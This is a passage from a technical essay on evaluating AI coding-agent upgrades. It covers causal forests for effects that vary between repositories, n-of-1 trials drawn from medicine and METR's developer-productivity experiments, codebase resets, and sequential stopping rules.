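The 12-point gap between low and high coverage is probably too large, because the algorithm picked this split from hundreds of candidates for its wide gap. To correct for this regression to the mean, Athey and Imbens propose honesty, which means using one part of the data to choose the splits and another to estimate the effects. The company sorts the 4,000 tasks from the other 50 repositories into the finished leaves and calculates the effects from those tasks alone. Suppose the effects are now −1 point for low coverage and +8 for high coverage, which narrows the gap to 9 points. The company can apply the usual standard errors for a fixed pair of groups, because these 4,000 tasks had no influence on where the split fell. In Athey and Imbens's simulations, confidence intervals from honest trees contained the true effect about as often as they should.

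The drawback is that each step has only half the data. This matters less in a forest because each tree divides the data differently, so the same repository can be used to choose splits in one tree and estimate effects in another.

An honest tree can still make pointless splits. If coverage made no real difference, the tree would still contain the split, but the honest estimates on either side would usually be close together.

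### From trees to weights

A single tree is unstable. With a different draw of repositories, the algorithm might have split at 40% coverage or split on size first. A causal forest therefore uses many trees, often 2,000 or more, each grown on its own random draw of repositories. At each split, the algorithm considers only a random selection of characteristics, which makes the trees less alike and their average more stable.

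Wager and Athey had each tree estimate the effect and averaged the answers. In the later version by Athey and colleagues, the trees serve only to decide how relevant each past task is. The weight of past task i for a new task with characteristics x is

αᵢ(x) = (1/B) × Σ_b 1[i is in L_b(x)] / |L_b(x)|.

B is the number of trees, L_b(x) is the set of past tasks that share a leaf with x in tree b, and |L_b(x)| is the number of tasks in that set. The weights add up to 1.

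Suppose an experienced user asks for a change to a Python repository with 30,000 lines and 35% test coverage, and the forest has three trees. In the first tree, the request falls in a leaf with 10 past tasks, one of which we'll call task A. In the second, it falls in a leaf with 20 past tasks, again including A. In the third, A is in a different leaf from the request. A's weight is the average across the three trees, (1/10 + 1/20 + 0)/3, or 0.05. Past tasks that often share a leaf with the request get large weights, and those that never do get a weight of zero.

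### Comparing residuals

With the weights in hand, the company could subtract the old version's weighted success rate from the new version's. Athey and colleagues get a more accurate answer by first removing what the characteristics already predict, a step they call local centring. Let Wᵢ be 1 if the new version did task i and 0 if the old one did, and let Yᵢ be the outcome. Two ordinary forests supply predictions: m̂(Xᵢ), the expected success rate for such a task when nobody knows which version will do it, and ê(Xᵢ), the chance that the new version gets the task. The estimated CATE is then

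τ̂(x) = Σ αᵢ(x)(Wᵢ − ê(Xᵢ))(Yᵢ − m̂(Xᵢ)) / Σ αᵢ(x)(Wᵢ − ê(Xᵢ))².

The differences in brackets are residuals, which are what remains after subtracting the prediction. (The full formula also subtracts the weighted mean of each residual, which makes no difference below.) *Leveraging machine learning to estimate individualized treatment effects in cluster-randomized trials* (2026) describes the result as the best local coefficient relating one residual to the other, which is in effect the slope of a line through the residuals of similar tasks.

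Four tasks with equal weights are enough to show the arithmetic. The coin toss makes ê equal to 0.5 for all of them.

| Version | Expected success | Outcome | Outcome residual | Version residual | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 0.4 | Success | +0.6 | +0.5 | +0.30 |
| New | 0.3 | Failure | −0.3 | +0.5 | −0.15 |
| Old | 0.9 | Success | +0.1 | −0.5 | −0.05 |
| Old | 0.8 | Failure | −0.8 | −0.5 | +0.40 |

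The products add up to 0.5 and the squared version residuals add up to 1, so the estimated effect is 0.5 / 1, or 50 percentage points. A simple comparison would have found no effect, because each version succeeded on one of its two tasks, but the new version happened to get the harder tasks. Four tasks are too few to draw conclusions about the agent, and over thousands of tasks such chance differences in difficulty mostly even out.

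Centring matters more when the chance of getting the new version varies from task to task. In simulations by Athey and colleagues, it reduced the squared error by more than half whenever some characteristic influenced both the treatment and the outcome (confounding), and made almost no difference otherwise.

The predictions for a task must not use that task's outcome, or the residuals will be too small. Athey and colleagues leave out one case at a time, but the company should leave out the task's whole repository.

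### Keeping repositories together

Honesty works only if the two parts of the data are independent, and tasks from the same repository aren't. Suppose one repository uses an odd build tool that the new version can't handle. If the algorithm divided individual tasks at random, about half of that repository's tasks would help choose the splits and the other half would help estimate the effects. A few splits on size and coverage could isolate the repository, and the tasks used for estimation would also show a large harm. The harm would be real in that repository, but it wouldn't be evidence about other repositories of similar size and coverage.

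The company therefore samples, splits and holds out whole repositories. *Estimating Treatment Effects with Causal Forests* (Athey and Wager, 2019) discusses how causal forests handle such clustered data, using a dataset derived from the National Study of Learning Mindsets, a study of American school pupils.

Standard errors also have to account for repositories. For a group of ten repositories with 800 tasks in total, the standard error of the effect would be about 3.1 points if tasks were independent. If the true effects among repositories with the same recorded characteristics have a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error of the average effect for repositories of this kind is about 4.5 points.

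### Checking the forest on new repositories

An evaluator can't check a predicted effect task by task, because only one version did each task, but random assignment allows a check on groups. The company uses the forest to predict the effect for all 8,000 tasks in the 100 repositories it set aside, sorts the tasks by prediction, and compares the two versions within each quarter:

| Tasks by predicted effect | Mean predicted effect | Actual effect | Actual effect in this quarter and all above | Same, minus overall effect |
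|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest quarter | +12 | +9 | +9.0 | 5.0 |
| Second quarter | +6 | +5 | +7.0 | 3.0 |
| Third quarter | +2 | +3 | +5.7 | 1.7 |
| Lowest quarter | −4 | −1 | +4.0 | 0.0 |

Predictions are well calibrated if they match the actual effects on average. Here a line through the four pairs of predicted and actual effects has a slope of about 0.62, so a 10-point difference in predicted effect corresponds to an actual difference of about 6 points. The predicted differences are real but exaggerated. A slope near zero would mean that the predictions were not useful. In the lowest quarter, where the forest predicts a loss of 4 points, the actual loss of 1 point is well within the margin of error, so the company shouldn't yet conclude that the upgrade does harm there.

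The rank-weighted average treatment effect (RATE) tests only whether the ranking is useful. It is the amount by which the actual effect among the tasks with the highest predictions exceeds the overall effect, averaged over every possible size of this top group. With just four sizes, as in the last column, the RATE is (5.0 + 3.0 + 1.7 + 0)/4, or about 2.4 points. A ranking unrelated to the effects would have a RATE of zero on average.

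*Agent Verifiers in Counterfactual Analysis* (Murugaboopathy, Alam and colleagues, 2026) divides the RATE by its standard error, calculated by the unit that was randomised. If the true RATE is zero, this ratio is above 1.96 or below −1.96 only about 5% of the time. The company randomised individual tasks but wants conclusions about new repositories, so it should calculate the standard error by repository. If that comes to 1 point, the ratio is 2.4, which is fairly good evidence that the ranking works.

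Causal forests don't always pass this test. Murugaboopathy and colleagues trained them on data from a trial of a programme for young people in Uganda, using several sets of characteristics. For income, every set gave a negative ratio, so the forests' rankings did not help find the people whose incomes would rise most.

The company should also find out whether it needs a forest at all. Suppose it wrote down before the rollout that it expected the upgrade to help more where coverage is high. It can fit the model

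chance of success = a + b × new + c × coverage + d × (new × coverage),

where "new" is 1 for the new version and d is the interaction. If this model's ranking has a RATE of 2.3 on the same held-out repositories, the forest has added almost nothing, and the simple model is much easier to explain and to test again. If the forest does clearly better, the effect probably has a threshold or depends on a combination of characteristics.

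These checks are reliable only the first time a company uses the held-out repositories. If it keeps adjusting its forest until the held-out results look good, it is searching for subgroups again and needs new repositories to test the final version.

### Why important characteristics may not be causes

Software for causal forests usually reports variable importance, which is roughly how often the trees split on each characteristic, with more weight on early splits. Even if coverage ranks first, that doesn't show that writing more tests would make the upgrade work better, because the company didn't randomise coverage and well-tested repositories may differ from the rest in other ways. Importance can also be misleading when characteristics overlap. If most of the company's Python repositories are well tested, the trees will divide their splits between language and coverage, and either one may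 look less important than it is.

Without random assignment, a split may not reflect any difference in effects at all. Ihlo and Behr (2026), in *Splitting the Difference*, give an example with six cases and a treatment that does nothing:

| Case | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Outcome | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Feature 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
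| Feature 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Feature 1 fully explains the outcomes, and treatment is more common where it equals 1. Splitting on it gives the correct effect of zero in both groups. But Wager and Athey's original forest scores splits only by the difference in effect between groups, so this split scores zero. Splitting on feature 2 gives an apparent effect of 0.5 in cases 1 to 4 and zero in cases 5 and 6, so the algorithm chooses feature 2 and reports a difference that doesn't exist. Centring reduces this problem. Ihlo and Behr instead propose separate scores for splits that reveal different effects and splits that correct bias, so that a reader can tell them apart.

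### When users choose the version

A causal forest relies on unconfoundedness, also called exchangeability, which is guaranteed when a coin toss decides which version gets each task. If developers instead give the new version their most urgent tasks, and the company hasn't recorded urgency, the estimates will be wrong no matter how many trees the forest has.

The forest also needs overlap, which means each kind of task has a reasonable chance of going to either version. The information in a set of tasks is proportional to e(1 − e), where e is the chance of getting the new version. This is 0.25 when tasks are split evenly and about 0.01 when only 1% go to the new version, so with the 1% split the company would need about 25 times as many tasks for the same precision.

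Poor overlap can greatly change an estimate. *A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Observational Causal Inference* (Chou, Alexandre and colleagues, 2026) describes a Netflix analysis of whether trying a new type of entertainment made subscribers more likely to stay. Most subscribers had only a tiny chance of trying it, and those who did were probably already keener on Netflix. A plain regression gave an estimate four times as large as the one from a workflow that checked overlap and dropped people who were very likely or very unlikely to try it. The smaller estimate is more believable, but it applies only to the subscribers who remained in the analysis.

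### Wrong estimates for unusual tasks

Even with 10,000 cases, a causal forest's confidence intervals can miss the true effect more often than they should. Wager and Athey simulated a treatment whose effect depended on two characteristics and rose to a sharp peak where both were high. The forest's 95% confidence intervals included the true effect 94% of the time when the data contained only those two characteristics, but only 73% of the time when the data also contained six irrelevant ones. The forest's estimates were still good on the whole, with about a tenth of the squared error of nearest-neighbour matching. But a forest averages over neighbouring cases, which pulls its highest estimates down and its lowest estimates up, and the intervals don't account for this. In the rollout, the forest would tend to understate both the largest gains and the worst harms.

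Cattaneo, Klusowski and Yu (2025), in *Accuracy Limits of Causal Trees for Individualized Treatment Effects*, make a more basic criticism. They studied what should be the easiest case, where treatment is randomly assigned and has the same effect on everyone, so every split follows noise. They proved that the algorithm will often split off a tiny group at the edge of the data, such as the few tasks with the lowest coverage, and that collecting more data doesn't fix this. The estimated effect for that group is based on a handful of tasks and can be far from the true effect.

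The algorithm gets many more separate chances of a fluke near the edge, because when the threshold moves from 5 tasks to 15, most of the small group is new. Moving a threshold near the middle by ten tasks hardly changes the two groups or the score.

The formal result is that, for any b between 0 and 1, the tree's largest error anywhere in the data is at least a constant times n^(−b/2), with a probability that doesn't fall to zero as the number of cases n grows. The error of an ordinary average shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/2), so four times the data halves it. With b = 0.1, halving the bound takes about a million times the data. Honesty barely helps, because few cases from the second half of the data fall in the tiny leaf. *On the Pointwise Behavior of Recursive Partitioning* (2022) had already reported that estimates from shallow honest trees can fail to approach the true effect at some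 points, however large the sample.

Cattaneo and colleagues also proved that the average error can be small in the same situation, because a leaf with 0.1% of the tasks hardly affects an average. A forest could therefore do well on calibration by quarters and on the RATE but still be badly wrong about a few unusual repositories.

The proof covers only single trees with no minimum leaf size, so it doesn't show that causal forests fail in general. The mathematical guarantees for forests apply when every split puts at least some fixed fraction of the cases on each side, which rules out tiny leaves. Cattaneo and colleagues reply that people often use less restricted versions, to which the guarantees don't apply, and that the restriction also has a drawback. If each side must get at least 20% of the tasks, isolating 1% of them takes at least three splits, which the algorithm may never make. Causal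 forests are therefore worst at the kind of estimate a company needs to find a small group of users whom an upgrade harms. The company would do better to use the forest to suggest groups and then collect new tasks from them.

### Differences the company didn't record

The CATE is an average, so the forest's confidence interval is for the average effect across repositories with the same values of all four characteristics, not for the effect in any single repository.

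The problem also affects clinical research. Brantner, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Precision Mental Health*, combined four randomised trials comparing the antidepressants duloxetine and vortioxetine to predict which would suit patients in a different health system. Patients with the same recorded characteristics may respond differently in different trials because they can differ in ways that nobody measured. Brantner and colleagues therefore estimated the CATE within each trial, with causal forests as one of the methods, and used the variation between trials to calculate a prediction interval for patients in a new setting. This interval can be much wider than the confidence interval from any one trial. They found no strong evidence that the better drug depended on the patient's characteristics, except possibly age. They also note that a single trial is rarely large enough to estimate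 reliably how effects differ between patients.

For the rollout, suppose the forest predicts an average gain of 8 points for well-tested repositories, with a standard error of 2 points, and the true effects there have a standard deviation of 10 points. The 95% confidence interval for the average runs from about 4 to 12 points. For one new repository, the 95% prediction interval runs from about −12 to 28 points, and the upgrade has roughly a one-in-five chance of making things worse. The company could be right to install the new version in all well-tested repositories, but each repository's owner would still have good reason to run a test.

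### Uses with language models

The closest work with language models is about choosing prompts. *Optimizing Prompts for Large Language Models* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) estimates how changing a prompt affects a model's performance on different queries. It represents the meaning of prompts and queries as lists of numbers, and separates the effect of the prompt from the difficulty of the query using double machine learning, which relies on the same kind of residuals as a causal forest. It then searches for the best prompt for each query.

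This method beat human-written prompts and other automatic methods on tests of mathematics, data visualisation and data analysis, mostly because it did better on hard queries. When the researchers replaced the causal estimates with ordinary predictions and changed nothing else, the results got substantially worse. This is good evidence that a prompt's effect varies between queries and that a causal model can use that variation. But the study compared prompts on benchmark queries, so it doesn't show whether an agent upgrade helps some users or codebases more than others.

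Two other recent papers combine agents with causal estimates, but they evaluate how well agents help with causal research and don't measure how an agent's own behaviour differs between settings. In the Netflix study, an agent carried out the analysis, and the subjects were subscribers. In the study that included the Ugandan trial, agents searched for background information about the trial locations, and the forests estimated effects on people.

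## Randomised trials within one patient, user or codebase

Even with a good causal forest, the owner of one well-tested repository might learn only that an upgrade will change the agent's success rate by between −12 and 28 points. To narrow that range, the owner has to compare the two versions of the agent in that repository. Doctors have the same problem with a patient who may not respond like the average person in a trial. Some run an n-of-1 trial, a randomised experiment that compares treatments repeatedly within one person.

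Randomised trials within one patient are nearly as old as the modern clinical trial. *Randomization Inference When N Equals One* (Liang and Recht, 2023) describes a 1950 study in which arthritis patients received a randomly chosen treatment at each of several visits. In 1986, Gordon Guyatt and colleagues argued for using the method in everyday practice. Doctors already tried one drug after another on the same patient, but Guyatt's group considered these informal trials unreliable. *Causal inference for N-of-1 trials* (Piccininni, Stensrud and colleagues, 2024) explains that a patient may improve because they expect to, may report an improvement to please the doctor, or may have been getting better anyway.

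### Comparing two treatments in one patient

In a typical n-of-1 trial, one patient goes through several pairs of treatment periods, taking the drug in one period of each pair and a placebo in the other. The order within each pair is random, and neither the patient nor the doctor knows it. The method suits long-lasting conditions and treatments that start and stop working quickly.

Suppose a patient with chronic pain completes six pairs of weeks and rates the pain from 0 to 10:

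| Pair | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 4 | 5 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Placebo | 6 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Difference | −2 | −1 | −3 | +1 | −2 | −2 |

The estimated effect for this patient is the mean of the m differences:

τ̂ = (1/m) × Σ (Y_drug − Y_placebo) = −9/6 = −1.5 points.

The sign-flip test described earlier for pairs of users also works for pairs of weeks, because a coin toss decided the order within each pair. There are 2^6, or 64, combinations of signs, and in six of them the mean is at least 1.5 points from zero, so the p-value is 6/64, or 0.09. A t-test, the usual test for a mean, gives 0.04, but it assumes that the differences follow a normal distribution, and six numbers are too few to check that.

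With m pairs, the smallest p-value the sign-flip test can give is 2/2^m, so five pairs can never produce a result below 0.05, even if the patient does better on the drug in every pair. Other ways of randomising allow more possible orders. *Anytime-valid inference in N-of-1 trials* (Malenica, Guo and colleagues, 2023) compares three schemes. For 12 periods, tossing a coin within each pair gives 64 orders, requiring only six periods of each treatment gives 924, and tossing a coin for every period gives 4,096. The last scheme could by chance produce a trial in which the patient never takes the drug.

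### Trends, carry-over and washout

Pairs also protect against changes over time. Suppose the patient's pain falls by 0.2 points a week whatever they take. If the drug always came second in its pair, every difference would include 0.2 points of improvement that the drug didn't cause. If a coin toss decides the order, the trend favours the drug in some pairs and the placebo in others, so it cancels out on average. The order drug, placebo, placebo, drug cancels a steady trend exactly, because both treatments have the same average date.

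Randomisation doesn't solve the problem of carry-over, where one treatment still has an effect during the next period. Suppose the drug lowers pain by 2 points immediately and by a further 1 point the following week. Some placebo weeks will then look better than they should, and the trial's expected result is a reduction of 1.5 points, less than even the immediate effect. Piccininni and colleagues note that researchers disagree in print about whether randomisation removes this problem. In this example it doesn't, because every possible order either includes some carry-over or hides it in the comparison.

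The usual solution is a washout, a gap that gives the old treatment time to wear off. *A Primer on Digital Health N-of-1 Studies and Single-Case Designs* (Daza, 2026) describes a sleep-deprivation trial that two researchers ran on themselves. Each of the eight three-day periods had one night of either short or normal sleep, followed by two nights of normal sleep. Only one researcher collected enough data to analyse. Short sleep at first seemed to raise that person's blood sugar slightly (p = 0.02), but the effect disappeared when the researchers adjusted the model afterwards (p = 0.66), so the result depended on the choice of analysis.

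A washout also discards information. Liang and Recht imagine two painkillers that patients take for two days at a time. One gives 1 unit of relief on the first day and 2 on the second, while the other gives 0 and then 2. A trial that records only the second day will show no difference, although any patient would prefer the faster drug.

### Statins and placebos

Many people stop taking statins, which lower cholesterol, because of muscle pain and other side effects. SAMSON, a British n-of-1 trial published in 2020, tested whether the statins caused these symptoms. Its 60 participants had all stopped taking statins because of side effects that began within two weeks of starting them. Over a year, each participant spent four months on a statin, four on placebo tablets and four on no tablets, in random order, and rated their symptoms every day from 0 to 100.

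The average symptom score was 8.0 in months without tablets, 15.4 on the placebo and 16.3 on the statin. The score therefore rose by 8.3 points on the statin and by 7.4 points, about 90% as much, on the placebo. The participants' symptoms were real, but the statin itself caused few of them. Half of the participants later resumed taking statins.

A larger trial, StatinWISE, gave 200 patients either a statin or a placebo in each of six two-month periods. On a 10-point scale, muscle symptoms averaged 0.11 points lower on the statin than on the placebo (95% interval from 0.36 lower to 0.14 higher). Statins could still cause muscle symptoms in a few patients even though the average difference was near zero. Identifying those patients requires analysing each patient separately, which is harder than it seems.

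### Why one comparison can't show who responds

Suppose 100 patients each spend one week on a drug and one on a placebo. Pain averages 5 points lower on the drug, on a 100-point scale, and the differences between each patient's two weeks have a standard deviation of 10 points. If these differences follow a normal distribution, about 31 patients will have had more pain on the drug. One week on each treatment is not enough to show that these patients are non-responders, or that a gene explains their results.

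The statistician Stephen Senn has argued for many years that this is a mistake. If D is a patient's observed difference, τ the drug's true effect on that patient, and σ² the variance of a patient's pain from week to week, then

Var(D) = Var(τ) + 2σ².

The σ² counts twice because both weeks are noisy. In this example Var(D) is 100. The drug might lower pain by exactly 5 points in everybody, with all the variance coming from good and bad weeks. Or pain might never vary by chance, in which case the drug really harms 31 people. The data would look the same in both cases, and another 10,000 patients wouldn't help, because each would also have only one difference.

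Repeating the comparison does help. If the drug works equally well for everyone, only about 10 of the 31 patients will do worse on it the second time. If the differences are all real, all 31 will. More generally, the correlation between patients' first and second differences is

Var(τ) / (Var(τ) + 2σ²),

so it directly measures how much of the variation between patients is real. Konigorski, Ried-Larsen and Schmid (2024), in *Digital N-of-1 Trials and their Application in Experimental Physiology*, cite evidence that people who seem to respond in one comparison often don't in the next. Taking many measurements within a single period probably isn't a good substitute, because a cold or a stressful week can affect all of them.

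The same caution applies to the two scaffolds with equal scores that each solved six tasks the other failed, because each scaffold had only one outcome per task.

### Random slopes

Evaluators can combine many n-of-1 trials in a random-slope model. For comparison j in codebase i, let x be 1 for the new version of an agent and 0 for the old one. The outcome is

y_ij = a_i + (β + b_i) × x_ij + e_ij.

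Here a_i is the codebase's usual level, β is the average effect of the new version, b_i (the random slope) is how far the effect in codebase i differs from that average, and e_ij is noise. If the variance of the b_i is zero, the new version has the same effect in every codebase.

Suppose a company runs six paired comparisons in each of 20 codebases and measures the logarithm of completion time. Within a codebase, the differences have a standard deviation of 0.5, so noise alone would give the averages of six pairs a variance of 0.25/6, or 0.042. The 20 averages have a variance of 0.0625. Subtracting the noise variance leaves 0.021, so the true effects have an estimated standard deviation of about 0.14. However, if the effects were identical, the averages would still vary at least this much about one time in ten. Partial pooling would move each codebase's estimate two thirds of the way towards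 the overall average.

Researchers who expect large individual differences can reasonably reply to Senn that failing to separate real differences from noise doesn't show that there are none, and that assuming everyone gets the average effect is also a guess. Some differences have a known biological cause. Daza points to drugs designed for one patient's genetic variant, for which the average over other patients means very little. Konigorski and colleagues suggest that differences between people may explain why trials of exercise for blood sugar have had inconsistent results.

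Senn's argument is about what evidence is needed, so it doesn't rule any of this out. Both sides recommend the same repeated trials, so their disagreement matters most when nobody has run them. For agents, some differences in effect seem likely even before such trials, since fine-tuning helped one model more with banking tasks than with insurance tasks. It is much less clear how large such differences are between real codebases.

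### METR's experiment with 16 developers

METR's experiments with software developers resemble a series of n-of-1 trials because METR randomised tasks within each developer. In the first experiment, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 people who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average (*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The developers listed 246 real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then determined whether they could use AI tools on each task.

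The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% interval 2% to 39%). Becker and colleagues estimated this with the model

log(time) = α + β × AI + δ × log(forecast without AI) + error,

where exp(β) − 1 is the proportional change in time. The forecast matters because the coin toss happened to give AI slightly harder tasks. Without that adjustment, the increase would have been 34%.

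*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* also gives an estimate for each developer, and 75% of them were slower with AI. One would expect about that share if AI had slowed everyone by 19%, so the result does not show that AI helped the others. The width of the interval for the overall effect implies a standard error of about 0.32 in log time for a developer with 15 tasks. With that much noise, about 11 of the 16 developers would appear slower and 5 would appear faster by chance. If one such developer's estimate were 19% slower, the 95% interval would run from about 36% less time with AI to more than twice as long.

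A subgroup finding can also come from a single developer. The only developer with more than 50 hours of experience with Cursor, an AI code editor, at first seemed to be about 25% faster with AI, which suggested that the others just needed practice. A second developer then told the researchers that they had misreported their own experience, which was over 100 hours. Adding that developer to the experienced group reduced its apparent speed-up to roughly zero.

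The experiment differs from a drug trial in several ways. The developers knew when they were using AI, and some said that being in a study had led them to overuse it. They could also choose the order of their tasks after the coin toss, so they might have left either the AI tasks or the non-AI tasks for when they were tired. And what they learned about using AI on one task could carry over to the next. But leaving out up to the first eight AI tasks from each developer made little difference to the result, so learning over a few weeks probably doesn't explain it.

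### The later experiment and its missing tasks

In August 2025, METR began a larger experiment with newer tools, covering 57 developers, 143 repositories and more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) concluded in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that its results were unreliable. The ten developers who had also taken part in the first experiment took an estimated 18% less time with AI (95% interval from 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new developers took an estimated 4% less time (15% less to 9% more).

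The main problem was that developers had come to depend on AI. Some refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without it, and lower pay ($50 an hour instead of $150) probably made this worse. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had kept some tasks out of the experiment for the same reason. One told METR that they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. This had already happened to some extent in the first experiment. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk having to do without AI.

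Randomisation can't correct for tasks that developers withhold from the experiment. Suppose AI halves the time for 40 of a developer's 100 tasks and makes no difference to the rest. The average reduction, calculated on the log scale, is 24%. If the developer withholds 30 of the 40 tasks that AI helps with, the measured reduction will be only 9%. The developers could probably tell roughly which tasks to withhold, because in the first experiment AI slowed them less on tasks where they had forecast a larger benefit.

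Other problems arose after randomisation. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them, so that person's work with and without AI can't be compared. People who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken. METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than its estimates, which is plausible because many of the missing tasks were ones where developers expected AI to help most.

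*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, March 2026) fits a random-slope model to these data. The average speed-up was 7%, and the developer who benefited most had an estimated speed-up of 25%. The model pulls each developer's estimate towards the average, so the 25% is less likely to be exaggerated than a raw maximum. But the post gives no margins of error, so it doesn't establish that the speed-up really differed between developers.

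TFD also found a speed-up of 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, compared with 5% on the rest. This agrees with the forecasts in the first experiment, but TFD reports choosing the one-hour cut-off because it gave a larger gap. TFD also roughly estimates an overall speed-up of about 20% if the missing tasks and developers are included, assuming that they made up half of the total and resembled those that benefited most. This estimate is a useful indication of how much selection could matter, but it is not a measurement.

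Variation between experiments may matter more than variation between developers. *modelling variation in the metr uplift study* estimates what repeats of the first experiment might find if AI's effect varied as much between studies as effects do in medicine and economics. The 95% range runs from tasks taking 55% less time with AI to taking 193% more. The range is this wide mainly because of the assumed variation between studies, but it is still a good reason not to apply the 19% figure to a different group of developers.

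METR has since tried giving everyone the same task. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of working time to make a model-training script run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Participants couldn't withhold tasks, and none had to work without AI. However, each person used only one model, so the pilot can't show who benefits more from Fable 5. METR couldn't have given each person the same task twice, because they would have remembered their first solution.

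### How much ten pairs of tasks can show

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new version of an agent saves time in their own project. They match 20 upcoming tasks into ten pairs of similar size and toss a coin to decide which task in each pair goes to the new version. The ten differences in log time have a standard deviation of 0.5, so the ratio of the two times in a pair typically differs from the geometric mean ratio by a factor of about 1.6.

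The standard error of the average difference is 0.5/√10, or 0.158. To have an 80% chance of a significant result from a t-test with ten pairs, the true effect must be about 3.15 standard errors, or 0.50 in log time. Since exp(−0.50) is 0.61, the new version would have to cut the time by 39%. Detecting a 20% reduction takes about 40 pairs, and detecting a 10% reduction takes about 180, which could be years of work for one person.

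Even this is optimistic, because the interval in METR's first experiment implies a standard deviation of about 0.87 for the difference between two tasks, after adjusting for forecasts. With that much noise, ten pairs would reliably detect only a reduction of nearly 60% or more. A developer who tries a new version on a few tasks almost certainly can't tell whether it is 10% faster.

### Resetting the codebase

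An evaluator who tests an agent without a human user can make a much better comparison by restoring the codebase after each run. Both versions can then attempt the same task from the same starting point, as many times as the budget allows. This removes differences in difficulty within a pair and prevents carry-over, where the first run affects the second.

Piccininni and colleagues' simplest model of an n-of-1 trial assumes that an outcome depends only on the current treatment, the person's fixed traits and independent random noise. This is a strong assumption for patients, but an evaluator can make it nearly true for agents by restoring the files, the agent's memory and every service it can reach before each run. Running the two versions in random order still helps, because the company hosting the model may change it, or its servers may slow down, during the test.

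As with success rates, repeated runs don't replace a variety of tasks. Suppose the differences in log time between the two versions again have a variance of 0.25, of which 0.16 is run-to-run variation and 0.09 comes from the new version helping more with some tasks than others. With M tasks and N runs of each version per task, the variance of the average effect is

(0.09 + 0.16/N) / M.

| Tasks | Runs of each version per task | Total runs | Smallest reduction reliably detected |
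|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 20 | 39% |
| 10 | 8 | 160 | 28% |
| 10 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 26% |
| 80 | 1 | 160 | 15% |

A single codebase may not have 80 suitable tasks with reliable tests, though, and repeated runs at least show on which of the ten tasks the agent's results really changed.

Resetting is especially useful for safety-relevant failures, because a destructive action in a disposable copy harms nobody. Detecting a rise in failures from 1% to 2% takes about 2,300 runs of each version. Few teams could wait for that many real tasks, but a company could complete the runs in a copy of one codebase within days. The result would apply only to the situations the evaluator included.

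### What a reset can't undo

Users can't be reset between versions, because a skill they learn with one, such as writing better instructions, carries over to the other even after a washout. Daza makes the same point about education, where researchers often settle for a single change from no teaching to teaching because pupils can't unlearn a skill. An evaluator can instead randomise different people to each version, as METR did in its pilot, but then can't measure the effect on each individual.

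Some of an agent's actions also have lasting effects. Restoring the codebase doesn't undo an email to a customer, a payment or a package upload to a public server. An agent that keeps notes between sessions may carry information from one version's runs into the other's, unless each version has its own copy of the notes.

Resetting the codebase after every task can also remove the effect that a company most wants to measure. Code complexity rose by more than a third in repositories that adopted agents, and that kind of harm builds up as later changes depend on earlier ones. To measure it, the company could keep two copies of a project for several months and let each agent version work on its own copy. One project gives only one comparison, so the company would need several projects to separate the effect from luck.

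For effects that fade gradually, evaluators can switch versions at random and estimate the effect of earlier periods as well as the current one. Liang and Recht model the outcome at time t as

y_t = g₀x_t + g₁x_(t−1) + g₂x_(t−2) + … + e_t,

where x is 1 in periods with the new version, g₀ is its immediate effect, and g₁ and g₂ are its effects one and two periods later. Online companies already run trials with random switching, which they call switchback experiments. Netflix, for example, has switched users between versions of its app every 30 minutes. The model assumes that effects add up and that the same switch has the same effect whenever it happens. This might be reasonable for a user getting used to a new version over a few days, but not for a deleted database.

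### Stopping early

Researchers will want to stop a trial before completing all the planned pairs if a new version is clearly doing harm. But checking the results repeatedly makes a false positive more likely. With ten evenly spaced checks and the usual 5% threshold at each, the chance of at least one is about 19%.

When the evaluator knows in advance how many checks there will be, stricter thresholds solve the problem. For five checks, Pocock's method requires a p-value below about 0.016 every time. The O'Brien–Fleming method requires a p-value below about 0.00001 at the first check but only 0.041 at the last, so a trial that runs to the end loses little power. Alpha-spending methods divide the 5% false-positive rate among the checks in a similar way, without fixing when the checks happen. Malenica and colleagues caution that researchers developed these methods for trials with many patients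 and have hardly tested them in n-of-1 trials.

Malenica and colleagues instead use a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that has at least a 95% chance of containing the true effect at every moment of the trial. The evaluator can check the results after each pair and stop at any time. These intervals are wider than ordinary ones, so a trial that doesn't stop early needs more data.

A test based on betting can remain valid whenever the evaluator checks the results. Suppose an evaluator suspects that a new version is worse, and starts with an imaginary £1. For each pair in which exactly one version fails, the evaluator bets half of the money at even odds that the new version failed. The money grows by half after a correct bet and shrinks by half after a wrong one. If the versions are equally good, the bets are fair, and the chance that the money ever reaches £20 is at most 1 in 20,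 however long the evaluator continues.

Eight correct bets in a row would turn £1 into more than £25, which is past the £20 at which the evaluator could stop. If the new version is the one that fails in 80% of these pairs, reaching £20 takes about 16 of them on average. Stopping after a run of bad luck tends to exaggerate the harm, so the evaluator still needs to run a fixed number of new pairs in a copy of the codebase to measure it.

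## Designing deployment evaluations that detect differences between settings

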